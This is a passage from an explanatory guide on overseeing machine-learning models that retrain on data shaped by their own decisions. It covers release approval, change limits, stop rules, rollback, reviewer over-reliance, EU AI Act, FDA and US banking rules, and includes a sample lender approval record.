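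Software can train candidate models as often as a team likes, because an unreleased model changes no decisions. But the pipeline should not have permission to change the penalty, the rules for selecting data or the share of random cases. Software can also calculate the fairness threshold that would close a gap between groups, but a person should find out why the groups differ before deciding whether to close it.

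### When software may release a model

Whether releases need approval depends on the strength of the feedback, the harm a bad version could do and how soon true outcomes arrive. The delay determines how many people a faulty model can affect before anyone could know:

decisions before the evidence arrives = decisions per month × months until outcomes are known

A lender that receives 2,000 applications a month and waits a year for repayment results would make 24,000 decisions before seeing the first results. The table gives reasonable starting points, based on judgement rather than a study.

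| System | Feedback | Harm from a bad version | Outcomes known after | Who releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed forecasts that don't affect admissions | None | Too few or too many beds | A day | Software, after standard checks |
| Code suggestions | Programmers react only to what they see | Usually a moment's annoyance | Hours | Software, within limits |
| Video recommendations | Strong for some items | Gradual changes in habits | Hours for clicks, months for habits | Software for small updates, with regular review of the total change |
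| Loan approvals | Refusals hide outcomes | Lost credit or unaffordable debt | A year or more | A person |
| Risk scores that prompt treatment | Treatment prevents the predicted outcome | Missed treatment | Weeks or months | A person, using holdout or trial data |

If a model could cause serious harm, a person should approve each release, even if feedback is weak. If nobody has measured the feedback, the operator should treat it as strong.

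### Controls and the failures they address

A *limit on change per release* stops one bad training run from drastically changing the system, but it doesn't make an unstable loop stable. It only gives people more time to notice the instability. With a signal of 2 minutes, a feedback strength of 1.2 and no penalty, predicted watch time takes four updates to pass 10 minutes. If each update can add at most half a minute, it takes 20 updates to reach 10 minutes.

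The limit should cover decisions as well as predictions. Suppose the hospital lets its predicted risk move by at most five percentage points per version. The predictions go from 40% to 35%, 30% and 25%, then alternate between 30% and 25%. The swings are much smaller than before, but doctors still stop treating the whole group in every second version.

A *minimum time between releases* prevents the loop from correcting the same error twice. It should cover the time people take to react plus the time outcomes take to reach the records. A lender that retrains monthly but waits a year for repayment results will release 11 more versions before it has full results for the first loans made under a new model.

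Small losses can add up if each version is compared only with its predecessor. If a release check allows 2% more error than the current model, ten releases could raise error by 22%. The team can measure the total loss against a *frozen comparison model*, which scores new cases but never changes. This comparison should use holdout cases, because the deployed model has influenced the ordinary records. Retraining is probably helping if only the frozen model gets worse, and the loop is probably doing damage if only the updated model does.

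*Protected data* from outside the loop, such as a holdout set or random approvals, can become less useful if the pipeline tests on them too often. If a pipeline tests 20 useless changes on the same holdout set, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The team should keep some outside data that the pipeline doesn't use until the final check.

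*Records of the model's influence* make it possible to later separate the model's effects from changes in the world. The pipeline should exclude from training any decision that has no model version attached, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the version afterwards.

An *alarm for alternating updates* detects loops that keep reversing their own corrections. Even in a settled loop whose versions differ only by independent sampling noise, two-thirds of changes will reverse the direction of the previous one. The alarm should therefore respond only to reversals that are larger than the noise and would fail the oscillation check in the release criteria.

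A *stop rule* specifies the conditions that halt the loop, what runs in its place and who may restart it. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend predefined thresholds that can trigger an investigation, a supervised update or, if safety is at risk, temporary suspension. Software should be able to stop releases immediately, but only a person should restart them, because with automatic restarts an accuracy monitor and a fairness monitor could keep undoing each other's repairs.

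An operator can stop retraining and keep the deployed model if that model is sound and only the latest candidate is faulty. If the deployed model is causing harm, the operator needs a fallback to replace it, such as an earlier version, a simple rule or staff decisions. When outcomes take a long time to appear, the stopping rule also needs to include early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments on loans.

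### What rollback leaves behind

After a team restores an old model, the newest data still reflects the influence of the model it withdrew. Suppose a video platform with a signal of 2 minutes and a feedback strength of 0.5 has settled at a prediction of 4 minutes, and the team restores a version that predicts 2. The newest records still show people watching for 4 minutes, so if automatic retraining uses them, the next model will predict 4 again.

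Discarding the records only slows the return to 4, because retraining on new data from the restored model still leads there. A team should therefore switch off retraining before it restores a model, and fix the cause before it resumes retraining. It should also label the records from the withdrawn version, such as user ratings of the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

Rolling back a model has to include its thresholds, calibration and data-processing code, because an old model combined with a new approval threshold may be a system nobody has tested.

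Rollback doesn't undo effects on people either. Someone refused by a faulty credit model may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, missed payments and got a lower credit score. The restored model may then refuse the same person because of that score. The lender can reconsider the refusals and correct its own records, but it can't reverse everything that followed. It can find the people affected much more easily if it logged which model version made each decision.

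### Whether reviewers catch bad updates

Human approval can be a weak safeguard because reviewers may rely too much on the model. Yousef and colleagues describe a study in which AI assistance made pathologists more accurate at detecting invasive cancer and high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells). But some relied on the AI too much and dropped a correct diagnosis of invasive cancer that they had made without it. Yousef and colleagues conclude that having a human overseer doesn't by itself prevent such over-reliance.

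The people in that study checked individual cases. Reviewers deciding whether to release a retrained model may have a harder task, because the evidence they see can look good. A reviewer at the hospital would see that version 2's prediction of 20% matched the latest records. The reviewer could spot the problem only by also seeing the earlier versions, the treatment decisions and the expected outcomes without treatment.

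Even a fairly good reviewer will miss some faults. If one in 20 monthly releases is faulty and the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones, there is a 52% chance that at least one faulty release will get through over three years. More frequent releases also leave less time for each review. A team that releases a model every five hours, as Cursor has done, produces about 34 versions a week.

An organisation can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a candidate model that has a known fault and is blocked from release. It can also ask them to record a judgement before they see the pipeline's recommendation. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a release, because otherwise the company can overrule their doubts, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

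### Investigate first or update continuously?

Yousef and colleagues treat retraining as an option once a team has investigated the root cause, "not an automatic response to every shift". They want every update to have a responsible approver, an audit trail and a rollback plan. Their article is a perspective from pathology, and they say nobody has formally validated their framework. *PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed checklist for research on AI in heart imaging but defers recommendations on monitoring after release to a later publication.

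The case for continuous updating starts from the fact that a model left alone can deteriorate. Yousef and colleagues cite a study by Vela and others that found deterioration over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. They caution against using this figure to predict how many pathology tools will deteriorate. The study also doesn't show that automatic retraining would be the right fix.

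In its December 2024 guidance on medical devices (hosted online by Innolitics), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wrote that one of the greatest potential benefits of machine learning is that it can improve through repeated changes, including by learning from real-world data. But the FDA was arguing for changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, not unrestricted updating.

Each position can be right, depending on the system. Retraining made the emergency department's bed forecasts much more accurate, and the model had no influence on its data. Waiting for an investigation before every update would have made the forecasts less accurate without preventing any feedback. If a model's warnings change the outcomes, new data can make a working model look wrong, so the investigation should come before retraining.

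### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has special requirements for *high-risk* systems, but they do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The sensitive uses include credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and the regulated products include medical devices.

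Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops.

The article doesn't limit feedback strength or prescribe a way to measure it. It also doesn't require a holdout set or define "biased", so a developer could reasonably argue that a model whose predictions match its records is unbiased, even if those records hide the effect of its own decisions. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions more generally.

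It is also unclear which forms of retraining count as continuing to learn. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description is a better fit for a pipeline that retrains and releases models by itself than for a model that staff refit once a year, although both can learn from data shaped by their own decisions.

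Article 14 covers human oversight, and the 2026 amendment left it unchanged. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their outputs and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't expressly require a person to approve each retrained version. Oversight of individual decisions could miss a problem that appears only across versions.

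A substantial modification normally requires a new *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 of the Act exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For credit assessment and most other uses on the list, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body.

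In a closed loop, a provider can fix the retraining procedure in advance but can't be sure what model it will produce. Limits on how much the model may change in each release and in total would help, because the provider could document the permitted range and stop the loop if a candidate falls outside it. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy the EU's AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification as of June 2026.

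If a high-risk system is in use before the new rules apply, they will cover it only after a significant change to its design. The amendment doesn't specify whether routine retraining changes a system's design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release under a written plan. According to a recital in the AI Act Explorer, an online version of the law, this monitoring is key to managing risks from systems that keep learning. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by September 2, 2027. Providers should add outside data and the frozen comparison model to their plans without waiting for the template, because tracking only accuracy on ordinary records could miss the errors a feedback loop creates.

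The amendment's new Article 4a already helps with bias checks by allowing organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. For some organisations, including those that use high-risk systems built by others, the text specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This makes feedback loops harder to monitor, because a bias can return after a successful correction and the operator would need the data again to see it.

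### US rules for medical devices

Manufacturers of AI medical devices in the US can use a *predetermined change control plan* to get approval for future changes in advance. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change over time. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

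*FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) explains that a predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them (including how to retrain the model), and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the specified changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly, and that other changes may still require a new submission.

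This structure could suit a closed loop because the manufacturer has to commit to its method before seeing the new data. But a manufacturer could describe its retraining and accuracy tests in detail without checking whether the device's warnings had changed the outcomes in the training data. A plan for a sepsis model, for example, should explain how retraining will treat patients who recovered because of a warning and how the manufacturer will measure risk without the model's influence. It should also set a stop rule. The three parts do not supply these details by themselves.

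### US guidance for banks

US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdraws that agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

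Under the guidance, good practice includes validating a model, usually before its first use, and monitoring it afterwards. If results persistently fall outside a bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The bank should also consider risks from models that depend on each other or share data, which could include feedback between them.

The most useful idea in the guidance for a closed loop is *effective challenge*, meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Reviewers may lack independence if they report to the team that built the loop, and they lack standing if managers can ignore them.

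The guidance doesn't cover automatic retraining or feedback, so a bank has to decide whether each retrained version needs a new validation. One of the guidance's main checks compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. A self-fulfilling model can pass this check, and the check leaves out refused applicants.

The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. If an AI agent decides when to retrain a conventional credit model, the guidance therefore covers the credit model but not the agent. The regulators still expect the bank to choose suitable controls for the agent. They also plan to request information about banks' use of AI models, according to Davis Polk's *Key changes under the federal banking agencies' revised model risk management guidance* (2026).

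### An approval record for a lender

An approval record should fit on one page and state what the organisation doesn't know. Approval should not depend on a total score, because a high score in one area could then make up for a critical failure in another. Yousef and colleagues use a scorecard that doesn't allow this. Likewise, a lender should not excuse missing logs just because its model is accurate.

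The record below is for an imaginary bank with $40 billion in assets that lends in the US and Ireland. It receives 2,000 loan applications a month and refuses 800. As in the earlier lending example, a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $1,000. The bank approves a random 5% of the applicants it would normally refuse, and we assume that 15% of them default.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict default within one year, and approve applicants whose predicted risk is below 9% |
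| Known feedback | Refusals hide outcomes, higher interest rates raise defaults, and refused applicants may not return |
| Measured feedback | Randomly varied interest rates give a strength of 0.3, or at most 0.6 in any group. This should settle, but the bank has not measured the other routes |
| Time to settle | Up to five releases to get 90% of the way, or more than six years. No trial has lasted that long |
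| Decisions before one-year results | 24,000 |
| Outside data | 480 random approvals a year, at an expected loss of about $31,000. The estimated default rate is accurate to about 3 percentage points overall, but only 6 for a group with a quarter of these loans |
| Software may | Raise alarms, train a candidate every quarter and stop releases |
| A person must approve | Recalibration, changes to fairness thresholds, every release and every restart |
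| Release limits | At least 15 months apart (three months of lending and a year of repayment). At most 5% of decisions on a fixed set of applications may change per release, and at most 10% compared with the frozen 2026 model |
| Stop releases if | Defaults among a year's random approvals differ from predictions by more than 4 points, missed first payments double, a group's usual decision reverses twice, or more than 1% of decisions lack a model version |
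| After a stop | Keep the current model if it is sound. Otherwise restore the last sound version with its thresholds, send borderline cases to staff and reconsider affected refusals |
| Sudden economic change | Staff may tighten the approval threshold by hand and must log the change |
| Responsible people | The head of credit risk approves releases. The head of model validation, who is outside the development team, can veto them |
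| Rules | US bank guidance applies but is not binding. EU high-risk requirements start on December 2, 2027, so the bank will document the release limits as planned changes |
| Decision, December 5, 2026 | Approved with human release. Automatic release refused, because outcomes take a year, some feedback is unmeasured and the data can't reliably detect a 5-point gap between groups |
| Approval expires | December 1, 2027 |
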